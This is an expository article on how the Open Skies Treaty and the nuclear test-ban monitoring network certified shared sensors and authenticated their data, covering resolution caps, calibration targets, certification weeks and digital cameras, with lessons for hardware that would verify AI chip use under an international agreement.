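# Jointly certified monitoring equipment in the Open Skies Treaty and the nuclear test-ban network, and its lessons for AI chip verification

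## Two treaties and the problem of trusting a rival's equipment

Jointly certified monitoring equipment is hardware that rival states have examined and approved, together or through a common body, so that each can rely on it to check whether the others are keeping an agreement. Two arrangements have used such equipment for more than twenty years. Under the Treaty on Open Skies, states fly unarmed aircraft with approved cameras and other sensors over one another's territory. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), stations around the world, including some in countries with nuclear weapons, record the tremors, sounds and radioactive traces that a nuclear explosion would cause. Both are relevant to the newer idea of hardware that would report on the use of AI chips under an international agreement, because its designers face the same problem of trust.

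The host state is the state on whose territory the monitoring equipment operates, and the monitoring party is the state or body that relies on the equipment's data to judge compliance. The monitoring party has to worry that the host might forge or block the data. The host controls the ground around the device and usually its power supply, so it could feed the sensor a false signal, alter the readings on their way out, or cut the device off at a critical moment. The host worries that a foreign device inside its borders could be used for spying. The device might take sharper pictures than agreed, pick up radio traffic that nobody agreed to share, or transmit more than its declared data.

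The easy way to address either fear makes the other worse. If the monitoring party builds a sealed box that nobody else may open, its data are fairly safe, but the host has to guess what is inside. A host that builds and services the device itself knows what is inside, but the monitoring party then has little reason to believe the readings. Certification, a formal finding by states or a treaty body that equipment meets the agreed specification, can address both fears, at least in principle.

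Both fears came up in the Open Skies talks, as Amy Woolf recounts in the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2000), a briefing for US lawmakers. President Eisenhower had proposed mutual overflights in 1955, but the Soviet leadership refused, saying they would simply legalise espionage. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in May 1989, and NATO and the Warsaw Pact began talks in February 1990. The Soviet Union at first wanted to close large areas to the flights. In November 1991, after the failed coup, it offered full access on condition that flights over its territory use Soviet aircraft and sensors. Its officials could then confirm that no unauthorised sensors were aboard. The East Europeans had the opposite concern and would not rely on Soviet technology to collect their data. The other delegations preferred to fly their own aircraft everywhere, but they accepted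 the Soviet condition.

### Open Skies

The United States, Canada and 22 European states signed the treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992, but it did not enter into force until 1 January 2002, mostly because of its ratification rule. Twenty states had to ratify first, including every state that had to accept eight or more flights a year, according to *Treaty on Open Skies*, a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington. Russia and Belarus were in that group, and in 2000 neither had ratified.

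The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) calls the monitoring party the "observing Party" and the host state the "observed Party". Every state takes both roles at different times, and quotas set how often. A state's passive quota is the number of flights it must accept in a year. Its active quota, the number it may fly over other states, may not exceed its passive quota. Any two states must also have equal quotas for flights over each other.

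A further cap keeps one large state from using up a small state's whole allowance. In a year, a state can make no more flights over another than half its own total active quota or half the other state's total passive quota, whichever is smaller, with each half rounded up. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) gives the example of Spain, which must accept four flights, no more than two of them by any one state. By comparison, the United States had to accept up to 42 flights a year, as did Russia and Belarus jointly, while Germany, France, Ukraine and several others had to accept 12.

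The parties renegotiate the distribution every autumn. According to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the calculation takes into account a country's area, population, and military, strategic and economic importance. The Open Skies Consultative Commission (OSCC), on which every party has a seat, then confirms the result. The commission meets monthly at the OSCE's headquarters in Vienna. It also handles compliance questions, and its informal working groups deal with technical matters such as sensors and aircraft certification. According to the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission* page, the commission decides by consensus, so any one party can block a decision.

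A monitoring party announces a flight at least 72 hours before its team arrives, submits a route at least 24 hours before take-off, and must finish within 96 hours of arrival. The route may cover any point of the host's territory, and the host may object only for reasons of flight safety. According to Woolf, three days' notice gives the host enough time to suspend a sensitive exercise, but the host learns the route only after the team has landed, too late to hide a large concentration of troops.

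According to Woolf's briefing, the flights were valuable to states without reconnaissance satellites, which could now collect hard information about their neighbours themselves. The United States and Russia had such satellites and stood to learn little from the flights. The parties used their right to fly steadily, making their thousandth flight in August 2013.

The treaty is still in force, with 32 parties, but its two most important members have left. The United States withdrew on 22 November 2020, citing Russian violations, and Russia followed on 18 December 2021. No remaining party can now fly over either country, as the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI notes. Vasily Pavlov, a Belarusian diplomat, told the review conference in October 2025 that the two exits had cut the treaty's area of application by 80%, according to *MFA* (2025), a report by the state news agency BelTA.

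### The test ban and its monitoring network

The CTBT bans nuclear explosions by anyone, anywhere. It opened for signature on 24 September 1996 but is not in force, because all 44 countries with nuclear technology listed in its Annex 2 must ratify it first. The CTBTO, the Vienna organisation that prepares for the treaty's entry into force, counted 188 signatures and 179 ratifications in July 2026, with nine of the 44 still missing (CTBTO 2026). The nine include China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States, which have signed without ratifying, and India, North Korea and Pakistan, which have not signed.

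Russia, the ninth, ratified the treaty in 2000, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation records, and revoked its ratification in 2023. According to Kommersant's explainer *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* (2026), it did so to put itself on the same footing as the United States. The treaty has looked no closer to entering into force since then. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reported that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume nuclear testing.

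The monitoring network exists all the same. Under the treaty the verification system has to be ready on the day of entry into force, so the signatories set up a staff in Vienna, the Provisional Technical Secretariat (PTS), which started work in March 1997 and has been building ever since. Its main product is the International Monitoring System (IMS), planned as 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 host states. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the state of certification at the end of 2025:

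| Facility | What it detects | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic station | Shock waves in the ground | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic station | Shock waves in the ground | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic station | Sound waves in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound station | Very low-frequency sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide station | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 80 | 73 |
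| Radionuclide laboratory | Radioactive material in samples | 16 | 14 |

The network has detected every nuclear test that North Korea has declared. It has also grown in states that have not accepted the treaty as binding. In 2025 the PTS certified an infrasound station in China and revalidated a radionuclide station in the United States, which means it reviewed the station's certification after a significant change to the station. The legal arrangements are less complete than the hardware. Of the 89 host states, 50 have signed an agreement or arrangement with the organisation about the facilities on their soil, and 42 of those are in force. On-site inspections, which would let a team look for evidence on the ground after a suspicious event, cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

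The stations send their data over a secure network to a data centre in Vienna, which processes them and passes both the raw data and its own analyses to the signatory states (CTBTO, 2025). Malcolm Coxhead and David Jepsen (2009) explain in *Putting the CTBT into practice* that each state, not the Vienna organisation, judges whether anyone has broken the ban, usually through a national data centre. They stress how unusual this is, because under the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the international body makes the technical assessment and reports on compliance. Every signatory to the test ban is therefore a monitoring party, and the PTS does technical work for all of them. A state that doubts Vienna's analysis can go back to the raw data, which is one reason it matters so much that the raw data are genuine.

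### Who holds the hardware

An Open Skies aircraft visits briefly and belongs to a state, whether the monitoring party, the host, or a third party. Most parties own no observation equipment and depend on those that do, which can be awkward. Pavlov complained that when Belarus asked Germany and Romania about using an aircraft, it was told there would be no dialogue under present circumstances.

Under the Open Skies Treaty, both sides have people on board regardless of who provides the aircraft. The host's "flight monitors" fly on the monitoring party's aircraft, and the monitoring party's "flight representatives" fly on the host's. Because a host might deliberately supply a poor camera, a host that provides the aircraft must normally fit all four permitted types of sensor at the maximum capability the treaty allows. To address the host's fear of spying, the treaty also bans carrying any equipment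 for collecting or recording electronic signals beyond what the aircraft and its agreed sensors need.

The short visit suits the host in one way, since the foreign equipment is on its territory for only a few days and under escort. But the aircraft then returns to its home country, where its owner could alter it out of sight of the host's inspectors before the next flight, so the host cannot rely on a single examination.

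An IMS station stays permanently on the host's soil, and an operator from the host country runs it day to day. The PTS in Vienna provides ongoing support, and in 2025 it supported maintenance or technical work at more than 130 stations and delivered 350 shipments to 63 host countries. Between visits, though, the host's operator is alone with the sensor, which gives the monitoring party more to worry about than under Open Skies. The host has less to worry about, because the states agreed the location and specification of each sensor multilaterally and the host, if it has signed the treaty, can obtain the same data as everyone else.

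Coxhead and Jepsen describe two protections for the monitoring party. Each station attaches an authentication signature to its data at the source, and the coverage of many stations overlaps. Several stations, usually in different countries, would detect most events of interest, so a host that doctored its own station's record would have to explain why it differed from the others. Overlap is a strong protection, but it depends on the effects of an explosion crossing borders, and a camera over a single airfield has no other stations' records to be checked against.

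### Genuine data and genuine equipment

The signature at the source relies partly on a hash function, which turns a digital file of any length into a short number of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing one digit of the file gives a completely different hash, and if the hash function is sound, nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A hash can therefore identify a file, but it does not prove where the file came from, because a forger who alters the readings can compute a new hash for the altered version.

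A digital signature adds that proof with two mathematically linked numbers, a private key kept secret inside the device and a public key available to anyone. Deriving the private key from the public one must require more computing than is practical. To sign a block of readings m, the device computes the hash H(m), combines it with the private key to produce a signature s, and sends m and s together. The recipient recomputes the hash from the readings that arrived and uses the public key to test s against it. The test succeeds only if s was produced from the matching private key and the same hash, so it fails if anyone has changed a reading along the way.

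Someone who holds only the public key can check signatures but cannot make them. The host and any third state can therefore run the same test as the monitoring party without gaining the ability to fabricate a reading. If the device and the monitoring party instead shared one secret key, anyone who could check the data could also forge them, and an accused host could claim that the monitoring party had invented the evidence.

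The most obvious limit of signatures is that they can't stop a host from blocking a transmission, which leaves the recipient with nothing to check. If the device numbers and time-stamps each block of data before signing it, the recipient can tell that data is missing but not why.

The other limit is that a signature protects data only from the moment of signing. If someone mounts a seismometer on a cushion, its readings will be useless, but their signatures will still be valid. Arms control specialists therefore use the word "authentication" for two different checks, which *Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015) separates. Equipment authentication gives confidence that the hardware and software report accurately on whatever they monitor. In practice, this means checking that a device is the approved one and does what it is said to do. Data authentication gives assurance that the data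 came from the specified equipment, within the right time window, and that nobody has altered them since.

Equipment authentication and data authentication can fail independently. Someone could swap the film from a flawless camera on the way to the laboratory, and a fake sensor could produce data with a valid signature. The host needs equipment authentication at least as much as the monitoring party does, because even if it is satisfied that the signed data are genuine, it may still want to know whether there is an undeclared antenna behind the panel.

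An AI verification module would be a device on or beside AI chips that reports on their use to another party under an agreement. It might report, for example, how many chips are running, or whether a group of them has done more computing on one training run than the parties allow. The monitoring party would fear that the host, whose data centre contains the chips, could feed the module false readings, disconnect it, or move forbidden work to chips without a module. The host would fear that the module could copy out its users' data or the weights of its AI models (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). It would also fear a hidden function, which is behaviour built into the device but absent from its declared design, such as a command that shuts the chips down. The module would be harder for a host to accept than a seismic station because it would sit right beside the host's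 secrets, whereas a seismic station records ground motion that instruments abroad can often detect anyway.

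## What an Open Skies sensor was allowed to do, and how that was measured

The Open Skies negotiators addressed the host's fear of spying mainly by limiting how much detail a foreign sensor could record. Article IV of the *Treaty on Open Skies* permits four kinds of sensor and sets the finest ground resolution each may have. Ground resolution is the smallest distance at which two objects on the ground appear separate in an image, so a smaller figure means a sharper picture. The limit is 30 centimetres for optical and video cameras and 50 centimetres for infrared line scanners, which record the heat that objects give off. It is 3 metres for synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from the echoes of its own radio pulses and so works at night and through cloud.

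The article also limits how many sensors an aircraft may use and how much ground they may cover. The aircraft may have one panoramic camera, which sweeps from side to side, and three framing cameras, one pointing straight down and one pointing out to each side. The cameras may cover the ground up to 50 kilometres on either side of the flight path. The radar may image only one side at a time, in a strip no more than 25 kilometres wide.

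### Where the caps came from

NATO at first wanted to allow every kind of imaging sensor. The Soviet Union would accept only optical cameras and a radar with a coarse resolution of 10 metres, according to *Open Skies*, a book from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

NATO wanted images sharp enough to tell a tank from a truck, which led to the figure of 30 centimetres. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence and Security Implications of the Treaty on Open Skies* (1993), a report for US senators weighing ratification, explains the reasoning. At that resolution a country can count its neighbour's armoured vehicles but cannot study the model of a tank or the equipment on it. This mattered to the Soviet military, which knew that American satellites took sharper pictures but did not want such pictures circulating among all the parties. Western governments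 also worried that terrorists might use the images to plan attacks.

Western states wanted infrared scanners because northern winters offer little daylight for photography. NATO proposed a 30-centimetre resolution limit for these too, but the Soviet Union argued that heat images that sharp would help someone plan an attack. The two sides settled on 50 centimetres.

The treaty capped radar resolution at three metres because the United States feared that a finer radar would give other parties controlled technology. Three metres is enough to show a building or a very large piece of equipment, but not to recognise a single vehicle. The US Defense Nuclear Agency then had to develop a reliable radar that was coarse enough to meet the cap and qualify for export. After early trial flights, UNIDIR's contributors doubted that such images would justify their cost.

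The caps are also the standard that a host's sensors must meet when it supplies the aircraft. The US government's article-by-article analysis, hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists, gives this as one of two reasons for having performance limits. But resolution alone is a weak guarantee, because a camera that achieves 30-centimetre resolution only at low altitude photographs a narrow strip. The Senate committee expected this problem with Russia's An-30 aircraft in the treaty's first years. The OSCC therefore agreed a tougher specification for later years. The host's panoramic camera would have to achieve 30-centimetre resolution from at least 8,000 metres, with a field of view of at least 93 degrees, which covers a strip about 17 kilometres wide from that height.

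The OSCC can admit better sensors by consensus without amending the treaty. But the optical cap did not change, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation noted that by 2017 commercial satellites offered 25-centimetre images.

### Rules against unequal and hidden capabilities

Article IV allows only sensors that are commercially available to all parties. The East European governments had pressed for equal access because they could not buy the most advanced Western sensors and did not want to rely on Soviet equipment. The rule also helps a host detect an illegal sensor. According to the Senate committee, a state using one would have to disguise it as a commercial product if any of it was visible. The host could buy the same model and study it at home. A good disguise might still work, but it would have to match a product that other states' experts could know well.

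The treaty bans even carrying equipment to collect electronic signals, mainly to prevent signals intelligence, the interception of radio and other transmissions. An inspector who finds such equipment therefore does not need to prove that anyone switched it on. A separate article forbids the crew to transmit sensor data during the flight. According to UNIDIR, this stops a state from using fresh images to direct an attack. The transmission ban also makes covert collection harder, because any unexplained transmission from the aircraft would be evidence of a violation.

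Finally, every sensor must have a cover over its aperture, or another device that stops it from working, while the aircraft travels to and from the observation flight. No one inside the aircraft can remove the cover or operate the device. The rule is meant to stop the crew from secretly taking pictures on the way, over the host or over a third state that had agreed only to let the aircraft pass.

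### What the owner had to disclose

A state that puts forward an aircraft must send all the other parties the technical information that Annex B lists for each sensor. Besides the type and model, the main items are these:

| Equipment | Information |
|---|---|
| Optical camera | Field of view, frame size, exposure times, filters, time between pictures, limits on viewing angle and altitude; the name, focal length, maximum aperture and resolving power of each lens |
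| Video camera | Field of view; focal length, aperture and resolving power of the lens; size and number of detector elements, light sensitivity, range of wavelengths |
| Infrared line scanner | Field of view, range of wavelengths, smallest temperature difference it can resolve, detector temperature, start-up time, limits on operating time and altitude |
| Radar | Frequencies, polarisations, pulse rate, nearest viewing angle, strip width, ground resolution, maximum altitude, transmitter power |
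| Photographic film | Types, width, resolution, length per magazine |
| Tape and other recording media | Recorder and media type, bandwidth, recording rate, capacity, data format |

Most of this information would appear on a manufacturer's data sheet. Annex B does not require circuit diagrams or software, although the certification procedure adds a description of each part of the sensor and its purpose.

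The figures let other states estimate what a camera can do before they see it. From 2,500 metres, a 150-millimetre lens records the ground at a scale of about 1 to 16,700, so a 30-centimetre bar is 0.018 millimetres wide on the film. An expert can compare that width with the owner's declared resolving power for the lens and film. Under Annex C the owner must also declare the height at which each camera reaches the 30-centimetre cap, which a test flight can then check.

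### Reading the bars

The test uses a calibration target, a ground pattern of known dimensions. For optical cameras, Appendix 1 to Annex D requires groups of alternating black and white bars. Each group must have at least two black bars with a white one between them. The bars within a group are equally wide, and the width changes in steps from one group to the next. The contrast between white and black must be at least 5 to 1.

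UNIDIR describes the German target, which is spray-painted on collapsible aluminium sheets. It has 19 pairs of black bars, ranging in width from 50 centimetres to 6.25, with each pair about 11% narrower than the one before. The aircraft flies parallel to the target and photographs it in clear daylight. Ten inspectors from different countries then examine the original negative through a magnifier, and each picks the narrowest pair that still looks like two separate bars. They discard the highest and lowest estimates and average the other eight, so no single state can change the result much.

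Software could read the target more precisely, but UNIDIR's contributors recommended it only as a supplement, because the procedure's credibility may depend on people from both sides being able to look at the bars and judge for themselves.

The states signed the treaty before they had settled how to measure its resolution limit. Specialists in aerial photography usually quote the width of a black bar plus the white gap beside it. The OSCC decided to count the black bar alone, so a treaty resolution of 30 centimetres is 60 centimetres by the usual convention. According to UNIDIR, many participants were disappointed to learn that the pictures would be much coarser than they had expected. But the images were still sharp enough to tell a tank from a truck.

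### From a bar to a minimum height

A camera resolves finer detail from lower down, so in practice the cap becomes a minimum height, which is greater for sharper cameras. Suppose the smallest distinguishable bar in a photograph taken from 2,500 metres is 25 centimetres wide. By proportion, the camera would just resolve 30-centimetre bars from 2,500 × 30/25 = 3,000 metres.

The OSCC adopted the full formula in its Decision Number Three of 29 June 1992. The English text appears in Tractatenblad's *Verdrag inzake het open luchtruim, met bijlagen* (2002), an issue of the Dutch treaty series:

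Hmin = (1/n) × Σ [ Hᵢ × (30 / Lᵢ) × (0.4 / Kᵢ)^0.45 ]

Here n is the number of passes over the target and must be at least five, and Σ means adding up over all the passes. For each pass, Hᵢ is the aircraft's height in metres and Lᵢ is the width in centimetres of the smallest distinguishable bar. Kᵢ is the effective modulation, a measure of the contrast the film recorded. If the white bars gave the film C times as much exposure as the black ones, K = (C − 1)/(C + 1).

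The contrast term corrects for the use of a painted target, whose black bars on white are easier to separate than a vehicle and the field around it. The treaty left the OSCC to choose a more realistic reference contrast between 1.6 to 1 and 4 to 1, and the OSCC chose 2.3 to 1, a modulation of about 0.4. The exponent of 0.45 came from laboratory work on several camera lenses. If the film in the example recorded the target's full contrast of 5 to 1, K would be 0.67 and the correction factor 0.79, which would lower the minimum height from 3,000 metres to about 2,380.

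Film does not darken in proportion to the light that reaches it, so technicians cannot calculate C directly from the darkness of the bars on the negative. Before the flight, they expose a strip of 21 known grey steps on the film and measure how dark each one turns out. The resulting curve lets them convert the darkness of the bars back into exposure.

The correction also makes it harder to benefit from a bad test. A poor score lets the aircraft fly lower, so an owner that wants sharper pictures could gain from testing in haze, which makes the camera look worse than it is. But haze also reduces the contrast on the film, and the correction then raises the minimum altitude. At a recorded contrast of 3 to 1, the same 25-centimetre reading would give a minimum of about 2,710 metres instead of 2,380.

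Repeated passes reduce the effect of a misreading. On the German target, the pairs on either side of 25 centimetres are about 28.1 and 22.3 centimetres wide, so misreading the target by one step changes the calculated height by more than 10%. If five passes at 2,500 metres, all with the full contrast, give readings of 25 centimetres three times, 28.1 once and 22.3 once, the corresponding heights are about 2,380, 2,120 and 2,680 metres. The average over all five passes, 2,390 metres, becomes the certified minimum for that combination of lens, filter and film, and a different film needs its own figure.

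Some specialists objected that the formula might not adequately account for atmospheric conditions. UNIDIR reports that later American data matched the formula well in clear weather.

In the Open Skies Consultative Commission's *Decision Number Thirteen to the Treaty on Open Skies* (1994), the parties agreed to calculate the pilot's altitude above sea level by adding the minimum height to the highest ground elevation along each leg of the route, then correcting for temperature and air pressure. If the ground rises to 400 metres, the aircraft in the example has to fly at 2,790 metres. Over the valleys on the same leg, it is higher than it needs to be and its pictures are coarser, which favours the host. If air traffic rules force the pilot to round to a standard level, the resolution may differ from 30 centimetres by up to 5 centimetres either way.

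### Measuring radar

Radar needs a different target because it records how strongly objects reflect radio waves. The parties used corner reflectors, each made of three surfaces at right angles that send a radar pulse back towards its source. American specialists measured how wide a single reflector's echo appeared in the image, while Russian specialists measured how close two reflectors could stand and still appear separate. The treaty allows both methods and treats 3 metres on the American one as equivalent to 5 metres on the Russian one.

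In October and November 1992, Denmark, Russia and Canada tested three very different radars on flights over targets in Hungary. That December, the OSCC adopted a procedure for measuring radar resolution. It requires nine equal reflectors in a square, 100 to 120 metres apart. Analysts measure the width of each reflector's bright spot at 0.707 of its peak strength, average the nine results, and use the known distances between the reflectors to convert the average to metres. They compare this figure directly with the cap and don't need to work out a minimum height, because this kind of radar does not lose resolution with height as a camera does.

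### What the test could and could not settle

A host can check that a camera stays within the cap without understanding how the lens or shutter works, because any change that makes the pictures sharper also makes narrower bars visible in the test and raises the minimum height. One rule could therefore cover very different equipment. In UNIDIR's list of aircraft, the British panoramic camera operates at 854 metres, while American panoramic cameras operate at up to 11,101 metres. The Russian Foreign Ministry made a similar argument when Russia moved from film to digital cameras, saying that the change brought no finer detail because the same 30-centimetre cap applied to both.

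Digital images brought a new worry because software can process them after the flight. Teledyne Imaging, a camera manufacturer, reports that some in the US Air Force feared such processing could take the pictures past the limit. UNIDIR's analysis suggests this fear was reasonable only in certain conditions. Software cannot recover detail finer than the sensor's pixels allow, but it can partly undo a blur that spreads over more than one pixel if the blur is known and uniform and the image has little noise. In one simulation, an airliner's four engines were indistinguishable in the blurred image but clearly visible after processing. A camera with a deliberate blur might therefore pass the bar test and later yield sharper pictures than the test had shown.

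This possibility came up with the German aircraft. A good camera has to fly high, which is a problem in low cloud, so Germany fitted its framing camera with filters that degraded the image and allowed it to fly lower. A photograph of the target was not enough to check the filters, so Russia asked for them and tested them extensively in a laboratory before it was satisfied that nobody could reverse their effect.

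An image that complies with a cap on resolution can still reveal objects smaller than that limit if they contrast strongly with an even background. In an aerial image of a sports field published by UNIDIR, white lines about 10 centimetres wide are partly visible, although each pixel covers about 70 centimetres of ground.

The radar procedure also has a gap, because analysts calculate some measures of false echoes from manufacturer's information supplied by the state presenting the radar for certification.

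The test covers only what a sensor does while people are watching it. It cannot reveal a second mode that the operator leaves switched off, or a radio receiver elsewhere in the aircraft. It also cannot stop a crew from later flying below the certified height. The Senate committee warned that monitors on board would struggle to track the exact height and angle of every sensor. Officials assured the committee that expert inspections could guard adequately against illegal sensors, but the committee concluded that nobody could ever be absolutely certain.

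## The week-long joint certification of an aircraft and its sensors

The flight over the bars was one part of a longer examination. Under Annex D of the *Treaty on Open Skies*, no state may use a new type of observation aircraft until its owner has presented it, with its sensors installed, to experts from any other party that wants to attend. The experts check that the aircraft and sensors are the declared ones, that each sensor stays within its cap, and that the covers used in transit are in place. They also settle the minimum height for each camera. The owner has to start about two months ahead:

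| When | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 60 days before | The owner announces the place, the seven-day period, the aircraft and its sensors |
| Within 10 days of the announcement | Other states say whether they will take part |
| At least 30 days before | Participating states send the names of their experts |
| At least 14 days before | The owner sends descriptions, photographs and operating instructions for each sensor |
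| The seven days | Ground examination, flight over the targets, joint analysis, report |

The OSCC decides how many experts may attend. The normal maximum is 40, with no more than four from any one state, but UNIDIR reports that the OSCC later agreed it could admit more.

The descriptions include each part's connections to the equipment that marks the images with flight data. The photographs show the sensor removed from the aircraft and filling at least 80% of the frame in one direction. The visitors can compare the installed sensor with the photographs and look for anything extra.

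### Up to three days with the aircraft

The ground examination may take up to three eight-hour periods. Before it begins, the owner hands over its own flight-test results, which show the resolution each sensor achieved at different heights. For film cameras, the owner also provides a curve showing how well the lens reproduces increasingly fine patterns. If the test flight gives very different results, the owner has to explain why.

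The owner must give the visitors access to the whole aircraft, supply power for the sensors and demonstrate how each one works. It must also open compartments and remove panels as needed to examine a sensor and its associated equipment. The visitors may take measurements and make sketches, and they keep their notes, which the owner has no right to read.

But the visitors may not damage the aircraft or alter its electrical or mechanical structure, so in practice they cannot take a sensor apart. They may bring video cameras, audio recorders and hand-held computers on board, but they need the owner's approval for any other instrument. Both sides inventory this equipment beforehand, and the owner can check afterwards that all of it has left the aircraft, because the owner also has to worry about someone leaving a foreign spying device behind.

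With the panels open, an owner would struggle to hide an extra camera or an undeclared antenna from dozens of specialists. The examination is much less effective at showing what the equipment does, because an electronic box can match its photograph exactly and still contain a circuit or program with another purpose.

### From the target to the laboratory

The owner then flies the aircraft over the targets. The owner's staff operate the sensors while visiting experts watch. Other visitors can go to the targets on the ground, and the owner must lend them the equipment to check that the targets meet the specification. The visitors may also watch the owner's technicians unseal the film cassette and develop the film. Both sides then analyse the results together.

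UNIDIR describes a full rehearsal that Germany held at Köln-Wahn airfield in June 1997. Forty observers from 20 countries attended, and each day the organisers divided them between the aircraft, the laboratory and the target, 80 kilometres away. On each of two days the aircraft circled over the target for about five hours, and technicians developed the film overnight with observers present. By the end of the week the participants had approved 24 combinations of sensor, film, filter and altitude.

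In 2001, a larger trial with five aircraft at Fürstenfeldbruck, near Munich, exposed a weakness in the measurement. A German target and a French one gave minimum heights that differed by 20%, because their bars were spaced differently. A camera certified with one target might have been allowed to fly at 2,500 metres, but with the other only at 3,000 metres or above. UNIDIR's contributors recommended that the parties agree on a single type of target. However, the arrangements that the OSCC adopted in December 2001 let each state choose the target for its own certification, which gave that state some influence over the result.

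### How a disagreement grounds an aircraft

At the end of the week, the owner and the visiting states write the certification report together and attach the photographs and test data. Under Annex D, the aircraft counts as certified unless these states cannot agree on the report's contents. In that case, nobody may use the aircraft for observation flights until they resolve the issue, so any participating state can block those flights by withholding its agreement.

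States that did not attend receive a copy of the report but may not reject its conclusions. If no state signs up to attend, the owner carries out the test flight and completes the report alone. These rules give states a good reason to send experts, and they stop a state that has seen none of the evidence from reopening the result.

A state that did not attend the certification can still raise a problem later. If any party's experience with an aircraft leads it to think that a sensor no longer matches the certified one, it can notify the others. The owner must then correct the problem and, on request, make a demonstration flight. If doubts remain, the parties can take the matter to the Open Skies Consultative Commission (OSCC).

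Annex D sets no deadline for resolving a disagreement over the report and does not require the objecting state to give reasons. The drafters were presumably thinking of disputes about measurements, which experts could settle by re-examining the film or flying again. But a state can also use this veto for political reasons or because it wants more time.

### One aircraft for the whole type

An owner has to present only one aircraft of each type and model with an identical set of sensors. The same camera, mounted in the same way on the same type of aircraft, should need the same minimum height, so the experts are in effect certifying a design. Russia had five An-30s in 2019, according to *Cooperative transparency* (Spitzer 2019), a conference paper by a Hamburg physicist who observed the OSCC's technical talks. Without the rule, Russia would have had to submit each one for examination, probably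 with nearly the same results.

The parties extended this idea in 2002. Ten states, including Canada, France and Spain, shared a pod, a container of sensors that each state could mount on its own C-130H transport aircraft. The other parties agreed that certifying the pod on one C-130H would count for all ten states. In return, the ten states had to take extra steps when testing the pod and provide information on their aircraft.

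However, the experts have examined only one aircraft and have to take the owner's word that the others carry identical equipment. A state that wanted to cheat could present a compliant aircraft and modify another. An owner that replaces or adds a sensor must give 90 days' notice and have the new one certified before using it, but an owner could conceal the change, so inspectors have to look for hidden changes before each flight.

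### The move from film to digital cameras

Film suited this procedure well. *Entering the digital era of the Open Skies Treaty* (Orych, 2015) explains that nobody can improve the resolution of a negative once it has been developed. But software can sharpen a digital image, so the OSCC's technical experts had to decide which cameras and processing methods to allow.

They had little choice about the change, because film was disappearing from the market. The OSCE's *Report to the 2010 Review Conference* (2010), which Scott Simmons presented for the commission's Sensor Working Group, notes that Kodak had dropped two of the three films it made for Open Skies. The group resumed work in 2005 after a break of more than seven years, and by the end of that year it had finished new rules for recording media and a common file format for images. In 2006 it began work on the Certification Decision, which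 improved the sharing of sensor data before a certification and added ways to resolve conflicts during one.

In 2008 the group invited seven camera manufacturers to present their products. The United States paid for flights with several digital sensors over its own calibration target and gave the images to every member of the group that December. In May 2010 the OSCC adopted the main decision, a revision of its Decision Number Fourteen on video cameras, and around the start of June it adopted a Digital Image Processing Decision. Digital aerial cameras could now fly under the treaty's existing category of video cameras. Most of the reservations had come from Russia, according to Spitzer's earlier *Open Skies in turbulence* (2011), but Russia was then the first to order digital cameras.

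The experts rejected optical line scanners because they could not control what the software might do. A line scanner builds up a picture row by row as the aircraft moves forward. Some models had two rows of detectors offset by half a pixel, and software could almost double the resolution by combining the rows. Orych reports that the experts found no way to disable this mode physically so that an inspector could verify it was off. They first excluded sensors with this ability and later banned all optical line scanners, because they all need complicated processing to produce a usable image.

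Other designs passed after testing. Cameras with several lenses stitch small pictures into a large one, and the experts wanted to know whether the image was sharper where the pictures overlapped. Polish specialists collected more than 2,000 results from almost 110 observers and found no difference. American specialists studied the many methods for turning a colour sensor's raw output into a finished image and concluded that the choice of method did not significantly affect resolution.

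Certification also became longer. Spitzer lists five steps in *Cooperative transparency*:

1. The owner makes lengthy test flights to find the right height for each arrangement of the camera.
2. It sends the other parties extensive documentation on the sensors, the processing software and the test results.
3. It demonstrates the procedures at a "precertification event".
4. The parties meet to resolve remaining questions.
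5. The owner holds the certification itself.

The US State Department said that Russia's submission of data on a digital camera in February 2016 began a certification period of at least 120 days, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN.

### The first digital certifications

Russia held the first certification of a digital sensor from 21 to 27 September 2013, with 58 experts from 22 states. A small Moscow company had designed the camera system, the OSDCAM 4060, for the treaty using consumer lenses and sensor chips. The system has 40 lenses in four sets. Three sets take colour pictures at low, medium and high altitude, and the fourth records near-infrared light, just beyond visible red. Metal covers can close off unused sets, so a monitor can tell which lenses are working without relying on a software setting.

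The experts examined the aircraft and the camera, watched how the system produced its image files and determined a minimum height for each set. Orych calls the event a success in the end, but "slightly problematic" because it raised new technical questions that the working group had to settle quickly. The United States took eight months to sign the report, which Spitzer attributes to US agencies that suspected the camera could gather more information than film. The camera flew its first treaty mission over Poland in July 2014.

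In 2016, Russia asked to use digital cameras on the Tu-154M Lk-1, a converted airliner with a longer range. It held a preliminary certification with 50 foreign experts that April. For the certification itself, 64 experts from 22 states went to the Kubinka and Maikop air bases, where they also tested a near-infrared sensor on an An-30B. They approved the equipment. Defense Mirror quotes Sergei Ryzhkov, head of Russia's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, as saying that Russia had run about 300 flight and ground tests over three years and had shared the results with all parties.

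### What American officials feared

The prospect of these cameras over the United States alarmed some American officers and members of Congress. In February 2015 Vincent Stewart, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, had already told the House Armed Services Committee that he was very concerned about how Open Skies was being applied, but would explain why only in a closed hearing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia’s Open Skies Flights Prompt DIA “Concern”* (2015) also recounts an exchange about whether the US European Command had opposed Russian requests the year before. Brian McKeon of the Department of Defense replied that other parts of US policy would reduce the specific concerns. A classified letter described the concerns and the remedies, so outsiders could not assess them.

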